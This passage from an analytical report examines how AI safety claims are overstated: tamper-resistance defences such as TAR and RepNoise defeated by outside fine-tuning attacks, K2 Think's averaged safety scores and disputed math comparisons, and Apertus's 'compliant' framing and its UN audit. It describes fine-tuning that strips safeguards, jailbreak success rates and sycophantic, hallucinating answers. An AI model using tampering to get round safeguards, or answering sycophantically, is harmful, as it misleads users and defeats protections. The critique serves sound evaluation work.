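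The other mistake was in the software that shuffled the data, which ignored the random settings the team had chosen. As a result, the test attacks presented the examples only in orders that had already occurred in training. In effect, the team had tested the defence on a version of its training data. With the error fixed, resistance varied from run to run at 1,000 steps but stayed consistent at 500.

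The team replaced its main results with averages over three runs, and average biosecurity accuracy after tampering rose from 31.3% to 35.2%. This change is small compared with what Qi and colleagues found, partly because the new figure is still an average and partly because the new attacks were mostly limited to 500 steps. The team does not discuss the changed settings that made an attack succeed consistently in the appendix, though it does say in the main text that resistance varied for some settings not used in training.

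The team responded well. It found the causes, published them, retrained the models and thanked its critics. The episode also shows how an honest group can overstate a result, because both mistakes could happen without anyone choosing a flattering test.

### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested more models under common rules in *TAMPERBENCH*. They used 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama 3 8B, including TAR and circuit breakers. For these, the team used weights released by the defences' developers, so poor results can't be blamed on the testers building the defences badly.

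Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and each of nine kinds of tampering. They kept the combination that produced the most harmful answers while lowering the model's general-knowledge score by no more than 10% of its starting value. Without this limit, an attack can look successful because the model complies with everything, even if it is now too incompetent to help anyone. In one such case, a model's general score fell from 59% to 18%.

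The grader StrongREJECT scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. The worst result for each of the 21 models was above 0.74. The undefended Llama reached 0.88, and CRL, a successor to circuit breakers, reached 0.87. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the clearest gain among the five. But even before tampering, TAR's general score was only about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some from answers that did not follow the requested format. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to tamper with.

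The exact scores may be unreliable. They come from StrongREJECT, and people in the Munich study rejected most of its flags. Taking the highest of 40 scores also favors those the grader inflated by mistake, just as taking the best of many Arena variants favors lucky ones. These errors should affect defended and undefended models alike, so they probably don't explain why the two groups scored so closely. TamperBench also measured refusals, so its results bear more on TAR's modest refusal result than on TAR's main claim about hazardous knowledge.

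The team reported these failures despite its ties to some of the defences. Stephen Casper, a member of the team, had co-written one of the five that failed, and the Center for AI Safety, to which several of TAR's authors belong, supplied the computing power.

The same study's results are somewhat more encouraging for defences with narrower aims. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned one defence, Booster, against this attack, one model's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. A version of TAR reduced another model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence still ended with a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher.

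### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried to prevent the problem earlier by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach it that knowledge from scratch instead of uncovering it. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

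The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, a far stronger result than TAR's. However, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that an attack of this length costs about $200, which would not stop a determined attacker. Obtaining suitable training data may be harder than paying for the computing, though Casper and colleagues consider this an open question. The post adds that these were relatively small models and that nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes with size.

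A model that lacks knowledge can also look it up. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer. Circuit breakers helped against this, but did not survive tampering. How well filtering works also seems to depend on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can create durable safeguards when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it targets a simpler tendency such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. They cite the SafeLM paper as an example of filtering that targets such a tendency. Another team found that filtering had little effect on gpt-oss.

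Kyle O'Brien is second author on this survey and first author on *Deep Ignorance*, so the survey's favourable account of filtering is not independent confirmation.

### How far claims and outside tests differ

Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. TAR fits this pattern, since its authors first claimed resistance to thousands of steps and later found consistent results at 500.

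It is unclear how much of this gap incentives explain, because outsiders also have more time, know the finished defence, and choose which defences to examine. Still, the errors favour the developers, as one would expect if groups stop looking for weaknesses once a result is good enough to publish.

Better tests would narrow the gap, but the survey lists several obstacles. Researchers have mostly tested tamper-resistant models against fine-tuning, and rarely against other ways of changing the weights. Testing every combination of settings takes too many resources, and nobody yet knows which combinations are redundant. Measuring an attacker's budget in steps, computing power or human effort can also produce different rankings of defences. *TamperTest*, another recent framework, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning, which should at least show when a defence begins to fail, and summarises the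 model's resistance in one number.

Few developers face any pressure to run such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. They also warn that the lack of common tests could encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

### Wording that the evidence supports

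Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state which modifications a defence covers and emphasise the worst result. Their advice might give the following for the three methods.

| Method | What its makers reported | A more defensible claim |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Adversaries could not remove the safeguard in thousands of steps | Hazardous accuracy stays near guessing in most tested attacks of 500 steps, but some common forms of fine-tuning restore it; general accuracy falls by about 11 points |
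| RepNoise | It prevents harmful fine-tuning | Some fine-tuning runs fail to restore harmful answers, but repeated runs or different settings can succeed |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps | The same, with the model size and the estimated cost of the attack, and a warning that the model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it |

Some of this wording depends on hindsight. Tamirisa and colleagues did not know about the shuffling error in August 2024, so they could not have disclosed it. But they knew that two of their 28 attacks had broken the defence and that general accuracy had dropped. Rosati and colleagues knew that stronger attacks could succeed. Both groups disclosed these facts in the body of the paper but made the broader claim where most readers would see it.

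Competition to be first may have contributed, because a group can more easily claim to be first if it describes success broadly. Rosati and colleagues called RepNoise "the first effective defence" of its kind, and a few months later Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method robust under their evaluation. The role of competition is only an inference. Tamirisa and colleagues openly state that they wanted to persuade sceptics the problem was solvable at all, and that wish would also explain the wording.

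The publication record does not show that candour would have hurt the chances of publication. Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that also accepted the critique by Qi and colleagues. A narrower claim, that a safeguard helps prevent accidental weakening, might also have been easier to defend. Many users fine-tune models for ordinary purposes and could weaken a safeguard by accident. Results for the weaker attack in TamperBench suggest that some defences can help when the tampering is brief and the data mostly harmless. Qi and colleagues count protection against such accidents as progress.

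## K2 Think: safety scores in a university's flagship release

MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, and the technology company G42 released K2 Think on 9 September 2025. The open-weight model has 32 billion parameters and writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. They promoted it mainly for mathematics, but also ran 23 public safety benchmarks on it. The scores averaged 0.75, which they called a solid baseline. They published all 23 scores, so readers can check how far individual results differ from the average.

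### Three accounts of one model

MBZUAI (2025) announced K2 Think in a press release that does not mention safety. The closest it comes is a remark by the university's president, Eric Xing, about "cost-effective, reproducible and accountable AI". Most of the rest concerns the model's size and rank. According to the release, K2 Think "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger" and leads all open-source models in mathematics.

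The *K2-Think* technical report (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also leaves safety out of its abstract. In the introduction, the team writes that its public service delivers "robustness, safety, and efficiency under real-world constraints". Section 3.1, on safety testing, is much more careful. There the team reports a "lack of generalized robustness" against attempts to get round the safeguards, and concludes that it needs to "thoroughly improve our publicly deployed reasoning system". Many people who read the introduction will never reach the safety section, though both describe the same service.

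### From 23 scores to one

Cheng and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into four categories. They drew 100 test cases from each benchmark and reported a "safe score", presumably the share of answers judged safe. They do not name the grader or state how many times they ran each prompt.

| Category | Benchmarks | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk content refusal | 7 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
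| Conversational robustness | 3 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 3 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Jailbreak resistance (withstanding attempts to get round the safeguards) | 10 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The headline figure, which they call the Safety-4 score, is the average of the four averages:

(0.83 + 0.89 + 0.56 + 0.72) / 4 = 0.75.

Each category counts equally, so each cybersecurity benchmark has a weight of 1/12 and each jailbreak benchmark 1/40. The weighting makes almost no difference to the result, since a plain average of all 23 scores is also 0.75. But it would matter to a developer who wanted a higher overall score, because raising one cybersecurity score from 0.4 to 0.9 would add about 0.04, while the same improvement on a jailbreak benchmark would add about 0.01.

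Five of the 23 scores are below 0.5, which means that more than half of the answers on those tests were unsafe. K2 Think scored 0.49 on requests involving physical harm, 0.47 on declining to help with cyberattacks, 0.43 and 0.37 on two kinds of jailbreak, and 0.35 on keeping its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) secret. Help with a cyberattack can hurt other people, whereas a leaked system prompt is mostly the operator's problem, but the leak lowers the average more. The jailbreak average of 0.72 overstates the protection, because an attacker who had read the report would choose the method that produced the 0.37. The averages for circuit breakers and TAR have the same weakness.

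K2 Think's score of 0.56 on HarmBench is also poor. It implies that the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 100 harmful requests, apparently without any attack. In the circuit-breaker tests, ordinary Llama 3 8B complied with 12.4% of HarmBench requests without an attack, and Mistral 7B with 57.8%. The comparison is rough because the samples and graders may differ.

Cheng and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these numbers. They could have printed only the average of 0.75, or dropped the weakest category and raised the average to 0.81. In the text, they also identify most of the weaknesses.

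The model card and a hosting company's page both give the average safety score but omit the individual scores. IFM's *K2 Think*, the model card from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, lists only the four category averages and the overall average of 0.75, without comment, so the lowest safety score on it is 0.56. Featherless' *K2 Think*, the hosting company's page, gives only the 0.75 and presents it as a sign of "efforts to mitigate harmful outputs".

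It is not clear what those efforts were. The card refers to "various techniques to reduce bias, harmful outputs, and other risks", but Cheng and colleagues describe none in their account of the training. They started with Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, fine-tuned it on worked solutions and general chat, and then rewarded it for correct answers to nearly 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and similar fields. K2 Think may have picked up its refusals from the chat examples, much as the imitation models of 2023 picked up theirs from ChatGPT. That could explain why it handles blatant requests well and indirect ones badly, but nobody has tested this.

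### How much of a score is luck

A hundred prompts is a small sample. If a model gives safe answers to a share p of n randomly chosen prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 0.56 on 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100), or about 0.10. K2 Think could plausibly score anywhere from 0.46 to 0.66 on a much larger set of similar prompts. Halving the margin would require four times as many prompts.

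Comparisons between models are even less certain. If two models each answer their own random sample of 100 prompts and score around 0.56, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.14, so a rival scoring 0.65 would not be clearly safer. Giving both models the same prompts usually narrows the margin somewhat.

The formula is inaccurate near 0 and 1. For K2 Think's best score, 0.99 on the HarmfulQ benchmark, it gives a range that extends past 1. An exact calculation puts the true rate between about 0.95 and just under 1. That is still a good result, but the failure rate could be about 5%, five times the measured 1%.

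Averages over several benchmarks are more precise because some of the random error cancels out. The cybersecurity average is also 0.56, but it is based on 300 prompts and has a margin of error of about 0.05. The margin for Safety-4 as a whole is only about 0.02.

Random variation in the choice of prompts hardly affects the headline figure. The choice of benchmarks affects it much more, since leaving out the cybersecurity category would have raised it by 0.06. Neither margin accounts for grader errors, which could be larger than either.

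### Solid compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues compared K2 Think's mathematics, coding and science scores with those of 11 other models. They gave no safety scores for any other model, including the Qwen model they started from. Without these, readers cannot judge "solid" against other models or tell whether the training made the model more or less safe.

Several of the 23 tests have the same names as tests that *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han et al., 2024) ran on 26 well-known models. Those models' average score ranged from 0.31 to 0.99 depending on the test, and it was above 0.9 on about a third of the tests. A near-perfect score may therefore only show that a test is easy, and some of the low scores could be due to hard tests. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the highest-ranked model in *Libra-Leaderboard*, also struggled to keep its system prompt secret.

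Li and colleagues also explain why they distrust simple averages. An average rewards a developer for improving one score while neglecting another, so they combined safety and capability by measuring how far a model falls short of a perfect score on both. The same idea extends to any number of scores:

1 − √(average of (1 − score)²).

Squaring the shortfalls gives large ones more weight. For K2 Think's 23 safety scores, this method gives 0.68, while the simple average is 0.75. Li and Han are also listed as authors on the K2 Think report, which uses the simple average.

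Soon after the release, a security firm that sells this kind of testing got past K2 Think's safeguards. The firm benefits from a quick success, but the result fits what Cheng and colleagues had already conceded in section 3.1.

### The dispute over mathematics

Outsiders paid more attention to the mathematics. Researchers at the SRI Lab of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, published a critique soon after the release. arxiviq's *K2-Think*, a newsletter summary of the technical report, was later updated with their findings. It lists contaminated test data, unfair comparisons, misinterpreted results for rival models, and an average weighted towards K2 Think's strengths. When the researchers retested K2 Think on the MathArena mathematics benchmark, it did worse than OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b. ETH is one of the developers of Apertus, a competing open university model, so it had a stake in the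 comparison.

MBZUAI's own tables support two of these complaints. The first is that the comparisons were unequal. For K2 Think's published scores, an outside model wrote a plan, K2 Think answered the question three times, and another outside model picked the best answer. The rivals apparently had no such help. Cheng and colleagues separately report K2 Think's scores without it, which allows the comparison below. The weighted averages for K2 Think alone and all the simple averages are calculated from their tables.

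| Model | Weighted average | Simple average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think with both aids | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think alone | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (Nvidia) | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 |

Without the aids, K2 Think falls from first to fourth among these models on the weighted average, behind an Nvidia model of the same size.

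The second complaint is about the weighted average, which counts every question equally. Of the 263 questions, 173 come from Omni-MATH-HARD, the only one of the four tests on which K2 Think beat all the open models in the table. In a simple average of the four scores, it would come third even with its aids. Counting questions equally is a reasonable choice, and Cheng and colleagues explain it clearly. But the press release presented the result as K2 Think leading all open-source models "across" the four tests, although it led on only one.

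The report also misstates a coding score. Cheng and colleagues write that K2 Think, which scored 64.0, significantly outperformed gpt-oss-20b, which they say scored 42.2. In their table, gpt-oss-20b scored 73.2, and the 42.2 belongs to a different model in the next row. This looks like a simple mistake, though it favours K2 Think.

The model card still shows the mathematics scores of the full system, while its sample code runs the model alone. Someone who follows that code should expect about 86% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rather than the 91% on the card. Section 3.1 does not specify which of the two the safety tests used. If they used the full system, the safety scores might not apply to the weights people download.

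### Version 2

The second version, released on 27 January 2026, has 70 billion parameters and builds on MBZUAI's own model, K2-V2, instead of Alibaba's. MBZUAI's announcement, *K2 Think V2* (2026), says the team removed training data that overlapped with the test questions and left out older scores measured under different conditions. It also cites an evaluation by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. These steps address several of the faults ETH found, although the announcement does not mention the critique.

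Safety is much more prominent than in the first release. The announcement has a safety section that refers to "the exceptional performance of our model's robustness and safety characteristics" and gives these results.

| Category | Risk level | Safety rate | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and public safety | Low | 98.2% | Violent, hateful, criminal or medical content |
| Truthfulness and reliability | Low | 98.0% | False or deceptive statements |
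| Societal alignment | Low | 97.3% | Prejudice and toxic language |
| Data and infrastructure | Critical | 83.0% | Leaks of personal information, and physical safety |

In the text, MBZUAI describes the model's performance in the weaker areas as satisfactory, with room for improvement in physical safety and leaks of personal information. It does not define "critical", which might mean that the pass rate is unacceptably low or that failures in this category do the most harm. Either way, it is hard to justify calling the model exceptional without mentioning that it fails 17% of these tests.

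The four rates average 94%, compared with 0.75 before, but the difference does not show how much safer the model became, because the two totals measure different things. IFM's *K2 Think V2*, the new model card, keeps the name Safety-4 but changes the categories. Jailbreak resistance and conversational robustness no longer have their own scores in the table, and physical safety now shares a category with data protection.

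The announcement also makes two direct comparisons with earlier releases. In the first, MBZUAI reports that the model now refuses 89.5% of requests to write code that exploits security flaws, an improvement of "over 66%". The earlier rate would be about 54% if that is a relative improvement, or about 23% if it is in percentage points. Neither matches version 1's closest published score, 0.47 for cyberattack assistance. MBZUAI may have run a new test on the old model. It did not choose the most flattering baseline, because a rise from 47% to 89.5% would be a relative improvement of 90%.

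The announcement also claims that the update "resolved" the previous model's over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues had listed "refusal calibration" as something to work on, but their safety tables give no separate score for harmless requests. The announcement gives no before-and-after figures either, so readers have to take the claim on trust.

Some real improvement is likely. MBZUAI credits the fine-tuning of K2-V2 for much of it, and the second version started from a model that already followed instructions.

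### Where the test came from

MBZUAI ran the safety tests for version 2 with libra-eval, a program Li and colleagues built for their leaderboard. MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025) describes libra-eval's developer, LibrAI, as a start-up based at the university and founded in 2023 with support from its business incubator. Haonan Li, LibrAI's chief technology officer, was then a postdoctoral researcher at the university. Xudong Han is the founder and chief executive, according to MBZUAI's *AI Startup Spotlight Series* (2024). Li and Han are listed as co-authors on both versions of K2 Think.

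The test framework is therefore not independent of the model's makers, and the announcement does not mention the connection. LibrAI has also been developing an evaluation product for organisations, so a prominent release that uses its software is good publicity.

The scores may still be accurate. The team included safety testers, an advantage many university groups lack, and the first report's scores, some as low as 0.35, suggest that these testers were willing to publish bad news. The software is public, so outsiders can rerun the tests on the downloaded weights. But an outside team might have chosen other benchmarks or graders, or looked harder for attacks.

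The only outside safety-related figures in the announcement are hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis found that the rate fell from 89% for K2-V2 to 52% for K2 Think V2. The rate measures how often, when a model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The drop is large, but the rate does not measure how the model handles harmful requests.

MBZUAI claims more than this evidence supports. It gives the example of a user making an investment decision from a collection of documents and writes that K2 Think delivers the "reliability required in such scenarios". The hallucination test measures what a model recalls, while the investment example depends mostly on reading documents correctly. The model's score rose from 33% to 53% on a test of reasoning over long texts, which is closer to that task. This gain is also large, but it does not make the model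 fit for investment decisions.

### What the release was for

National prestige is the easiest incentive to document because the organisations involved state it openly. The first press release calls K2 Think "a defining moment for AI in the UAE" and presents it as a way to make Abu Dhabi a global leader. On the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifas contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025) describes the model as "a bold statement of intent on the global stage". MBZUAI (2026) announced the second version as "a major milestone for the UAE's technological sovereignty". The company, the university and the government also share leadership, since G42's chief executive sits on MBZUAI's board and on Abu Dhabi's AI council.

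This audience differs from the reviewers and hiring committees who judge most academic work. A rank or a size ratio is easy to put in a headline. For a small country, a small model that beats one 20 times larger makes a better story than a safety score of 0.75 with no other models' scores for comparison. The pressure to appeal to this audience could explain why MBZUAI promoted the mathematics so heavily and left safety out of the first press release. It could also explain the generous comparisons, though ordinary enthusiasm and haste would explain them too.

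The press release claimed more than the results supported. Its subheading describes performance "on par with the most advanced reasoning models", but in the technical report's table, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.2 in mathematics and K2 Think scored 68.0. *UAE's MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025), a report in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, was more cautious, noting that the university did not claim to match the strongest systems in every area.

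MBZUAI also overstated the model's openness. In September 2025, it called K2 Think fully open source, "from training data and parameter weights to software code". Four months later, it announced that the second version was the first to be open from end to end, including the pretraining data. The earlier claim had evidently been too broad, and MBZUAI narrowed it when it had a more open model to promote.

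Incentives explain the first set of safety scores less well. MBZUAI had little reason to publish five scores below 0.5 if it wanted safety to help sell K2 Think. More plausibly, safety mattered too little to the launch for anyone to polish the results. In the second release, the scores were much better and the praise was stronger. This fits a group that advertises safety only when its scores are good, but it also fits one that had done more safety work and wanted to report it.

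## Apertus: a public university model presented as compliant

Apertus, Latin for "open", came out in September 2025, the same month as K2 Think, but its makers promote it mainly for how they built it. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained the open-weight model in 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on text in 1,811 languages. In the technical report, EPFL and its partners call the models "trustworthy, capable, and data-compliant". "Compliant" here is mostly a claim about training data and has little bearing on how Apertus responds to harmful requests, though a reader could easily assume otherwise.

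### What the team did to comply

Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in place when the crawler visited. The Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions to text collected since 2013. They checked the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text, and removed those that blocked AI crawlers as of that date. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data. The team used only permissively licensed code and fine-tuning data. They also masked email addresses and bank account numbers in most of the text.

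To limit copying, the Apertus team used a training method that skips some words, so that the model cannot easily memorize a passage. They tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. On average, the models reproduced these passages no better than ones they had never seen. The models reproduced 22 of 10,672 passages nearly word for word, all from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appear across the web in slightly different versions.

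These efforts are unusual, and outsiders can check them because the team published its code and data sources. Describing the model as "compliant" still involves some judgement. The team treated a site's text as usable if the site had no robots.txt file. On the legality of the training under Swiss law, it cites an assessment by two lawyers from the firm Vischer, both of whom it also lists as project advisers.

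The team wrote in 2025 that its filtering was meant to produce models that comply with the data provisions of the EU AI Act. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the second version. They published a summary of the training data using the European Commission's template and a document on transparency and copyright, but wrote that they "make no claim about their legal sufficiency".

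Even full compliance would be little evidence of how Apertus behaves, because a model of its size can comply without anyone testing how it handles a harmful request. As adopted in 2024, the act requires makers of general-purpose models to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. It requires adversarial testing only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. EPFL and its partners estimate that training the larger Apertus model took 6.74 × 10^24, about two thirds of that threshold.

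### Where the two meanings blur

The technical report's "Data Compliance" section covers opt-outs, personal data and toxicity filtering, though the last is a safety measure. The team scored web text in nine languages for toxicity and removed the most toxic 5% in each. This filtering supports a claim about how the model was designed, but SafeLM's developers found that filtering alone can leave a model slightly easier to attack.

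The safety section mixes compliance and safety more seriously. Safety training alone cannot keep dangerous knowledge from users who modify the weights, so the team points to its data compliance measures, including author opt-outs. But opt-outs protect publishers, and they keep hazardous knowledge out of the training data only if the publishers who hold it happen to have opted out.

Later results suggest that the filtering did not keep much of it out. On WMDP, where guessing gives about 25%, Xu and colleagues report 51.4% for the original 8B model and 54.9% for the 70B. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.1%.

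Compliance may even have made the model slightly worse on safety tests. EPFL and its partners fine-tuned an unfinished 8B model on one collection of examples, with and without the restrictively licensed ones. Removing these lowered the score on ToxiGen, a test of recognising implied hate speech, from 64.2% to 59.8%, and on the bias benchmark BBQ from 44.3% to 41.7%. TruthfulQA rose from 48.6% to 51.8%. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them. (The team gives the average loss across 13 benchmarks as 5.8%, but that figure matches the BBQ column alone. The average of all 13 fell by about 7%.)

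### Training on a Swiss charter

After fine-tuning the models on about four million examples, the team trained them to prefer better answers. For each prompt, the model wrote ten reference answers, and a grader scored them. The reward R for any other answer is the share of the ten that scored no higher, so an answer that matches or beats nine of them gets 0.9. Training then tries to make

β × log(new probability / old probability) = R − β × log Z,

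where the probabilities are the model's chances of giving that answer, β controls how far the model may move, and Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) keeps the probabilities adding up to one. With β = 1, an answer with a reward of 0.9 should become about 1.4 times as likely as before, and one with a reward of 0.1 about 0.6 times as likely. The team adjusted β for the length of the answer and in practice pushed much harder than this.

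The Apertus team used an existing grader trained on human preferences to score answers to about 380,000 ordinary prompts. For about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rated each answer from 1 to 9 on how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter. The team wrote the charter's 11 articles for the project, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. One article covers preventing harm, including by refusing harmful requests.

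The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, and 97% of non-neutral responses favoured chatbots following its principles. This gives the charter some legitimacy, but few people would object to principles like clear answers and sound reasoning, and the survey did not test whether Apertus follows them. The grading is also somewhat circular, because Qwen3-32B wrote some of the answers it graded, and the team checked its grading on answers that Qwen3-32B had deliberately made worse.

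### Safety scores and admitted limits

The team compared Apertus with 18 other models, whereas the K2 Think report gave no safety scores for any rival. The table shows some of the HarmBench attack success rates.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Human-written jailbreaks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3% | 36.2% | 31.9% |
| Apertus 8B | 16.2% | 39.0% | 35.2% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 5.3% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
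| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7% | 25.1% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7% | 41.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.1% | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.1% | 53.5% | 49.4% |

The overall figures appear to weight jailbreaks five times as heavily as plain requests. Apertus 70B does well on plain requests, but over a third of the jailbreaks work. EPFL and its partners acknowledge that Apertus does worse on HarmBench than most other fully open models, meaning those whose makers also publish the training data and code. Over-refusal could explain some of the lower rates, but they did not measure it.

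The Apertus team also states that they "do not pursue jailbreak resistance", because deployers have to add safeguards anyway. The team had relevant expertise, since its advisers included Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote two of the re-tests that defeated published defences. The choice is defensible for open weights, but a "trustworthy" Apertus product then depends heavily on the deployer's work. The team advises deploying the models only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing".

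### The audit with the UN computing centre

The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) had such testing done before the public release of a system that answers questions about World Bank documents. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and Apertus writes an answer from them. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), published in July, describes a four-layer audit of the system. The same tests were run on a copy that used OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of Apertus.

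| Layer | Test | Apertus system | GPT-5 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (lower is better) | HarmBench, 320 requests, official grader | 2.2% | 0% |
| | The same answers, second grader | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| | JailbreakBench, 100 requests | 0% | 0% |
| | StrongREJECT, 313 requests | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Out-of-scope questions declined | 496 on related topics but not answerable from the documents | 22.6% | 72.2% |
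| | 200 trivia questions | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Hallucination (correct answers) | 189 questions about single facts | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| | 136 questions built from linked passages | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Sycophancy (false premises corrected) | 110 questions containing a false claim | 7.3% | 18.2% |

Some of the errors would be hard for a user to spot. When asked which character Richard Wilson played in a British sitcom, Apertus responded that the documents did not mention it, then gave an invented name as "definitely" correct. In an answer about World Bank financing, it used real figures but assigned them to the wrong countries. The two systems scored almost the same (94.0% and 94.6% on the linked passages) on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers, so an audit that relied on this measure would have missed most of the problem.

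The sycophancy result is weaker than the reported figure suggests. Dandapani and colleagues describe Apertus as accepting 92.7% of false premises, but that figure counts every answer that didn't explicitly correct the premise, which can include answers saying only that the documents don't cover the matter. Even when the premise was true, Apertus answered only 15 of the 110 questions correctly and the GPT-5 system 24. GPT-5 without documents answered 74 correctly, so the search program may often have failed to find the right passage. On the questions each system answered correctly when the premise was true, Apertus and the GPT-5 system missed false premises about equally often (53% and 54%), though these samples are very small.

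### Did the deployed system's safeguards help?

HarmBench is the only test in the audit with a published result for Apertus on its own. Dandapani and colleagues describe the system's 2.2% as an order-of-magnitude drop from the bare model's 31.9% on direct requests. But 31.9% is the overall rate, which mostly covers jailbreaks. The 70B model's rate on direct requests was 10.3%.

The 2.2% is doubtful too. The official grader failed on 47.5% of Apertus's answers because they were too long, and the audit in effect counts these as safe. The grader flagged seven of the roughly 168 answers it could process, or about 4%. The second grader processed all 320 answers and flagged 41, or 12.8%. It may have flagged too many, since a person who checked 46 of its verdicts disagreed with four, all of them false alarms.

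If the system runs on the 70B model, the fair comparison is between a harmful-answer rate of 10.3% without the added safeguards and one between 2% and 13% with them. The safeguards may therefore have prevented most harmful answers or none.

Dandapani and colleagues disclose the official grader's failures and name the second grader as their main one. But in the abstract they report the official grader's result, which puts Apertus 2.19 percentage points behind GPT-5 on HarmBench. With the second grader, the gap is 12.5 points.

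### How independent was the audit?

Dandapani and colleagues call their evaluation independent. Three of the six authors work for UNICC, whose system they were testing, and three are from EPFL. Martin Jaggi is one of the three leaders of the Apertus project, and Bettina Messmer is on its core team. The Canton of Geneva provided financial support through UNICC. UNICC and EPFL therefore both had an interest in the result.

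The conflict of interest did not stop them from publishing poor scores, and they released their code so that others can repeat the tests. It matters more for how they interpret the scores. They conclude that the gaps with GPT-5 appear to reflect the safeguards and retrieval controls around the model, "not the base model itself". But both systems used the same retrieval set-up, so most of the difference must come from the models, including their safety training, or from protections that OpenAI adds to its own service. An auditor with no ties to Apertus might have been slower to rule out the model as a cause. UNICC also had reason to prefer this interpretation, because it can improve its safeguards more easily than it can replace the model.

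An independent audit would need authors from outside both institutions who choose the tests and control publication. Outsiders can audit the weights without anyone's permission, but they would need UNICC's cooperation to test its full system.

### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The second version, from October 2026, can process images and sound. Xu and colleagues also changed the safety training. They first trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. For the 8B model, they then added a short stage on the charter, using 8,354 safety prompts. A grader model generated suggestions from the charter and a draft answer, and the 8B model learned to answer as if it had been given those suggestions.

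The charter stage seemed to damage the 70B model's mathematics, so the team released the model without it. They later traced the damage to a mismatched software setting. With that fixed, the stage improved charter scores by only 2.4%, so leaving it out probably made little difference. Earlier preference training had already raised the scores by about 21 points.

The team used some benchmarks to guide the safety training and kept others aside as a check.

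| Test | Guided the training? | 8B: version 1.0 → 1.5 | 70B: version 1.0 → 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (higher is better) | Yes | 65.2% → 67.6% | 68.6% → 80.5% |
| ToxiGen (higher is better) | Yes | 70.4% → 81.8% | 62.5% → 86.8% |
| HarmBench, overall (lower is better) | No | 35.2% → 26.5% | 31.9% → 29.1% |
| Toxic text in several languages (lower is better) | No | 4.7% → 7.9% | 3.7% → 7.0% |

The 70B model's large gains are all on tests that guided its training. On the held-out tests, its HarmBench score improved slightly and toxicity increased. Xu and colleagues write that toxicity is "low throughout" but don't mention the increase. They deserve credit for disclosing which tests guided the training, since most readers could not have worked it out.

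The original 8B model's baseline score also changed. In the 2025 report, it scored 80.2% on ToxiGen, about ten points higher than in the new table. Version 1.5 scored less than two points above that earlier figure. Testing both versions under the same conditions is the right method, but the difference shows how much the same model's score can vary between evaluations.

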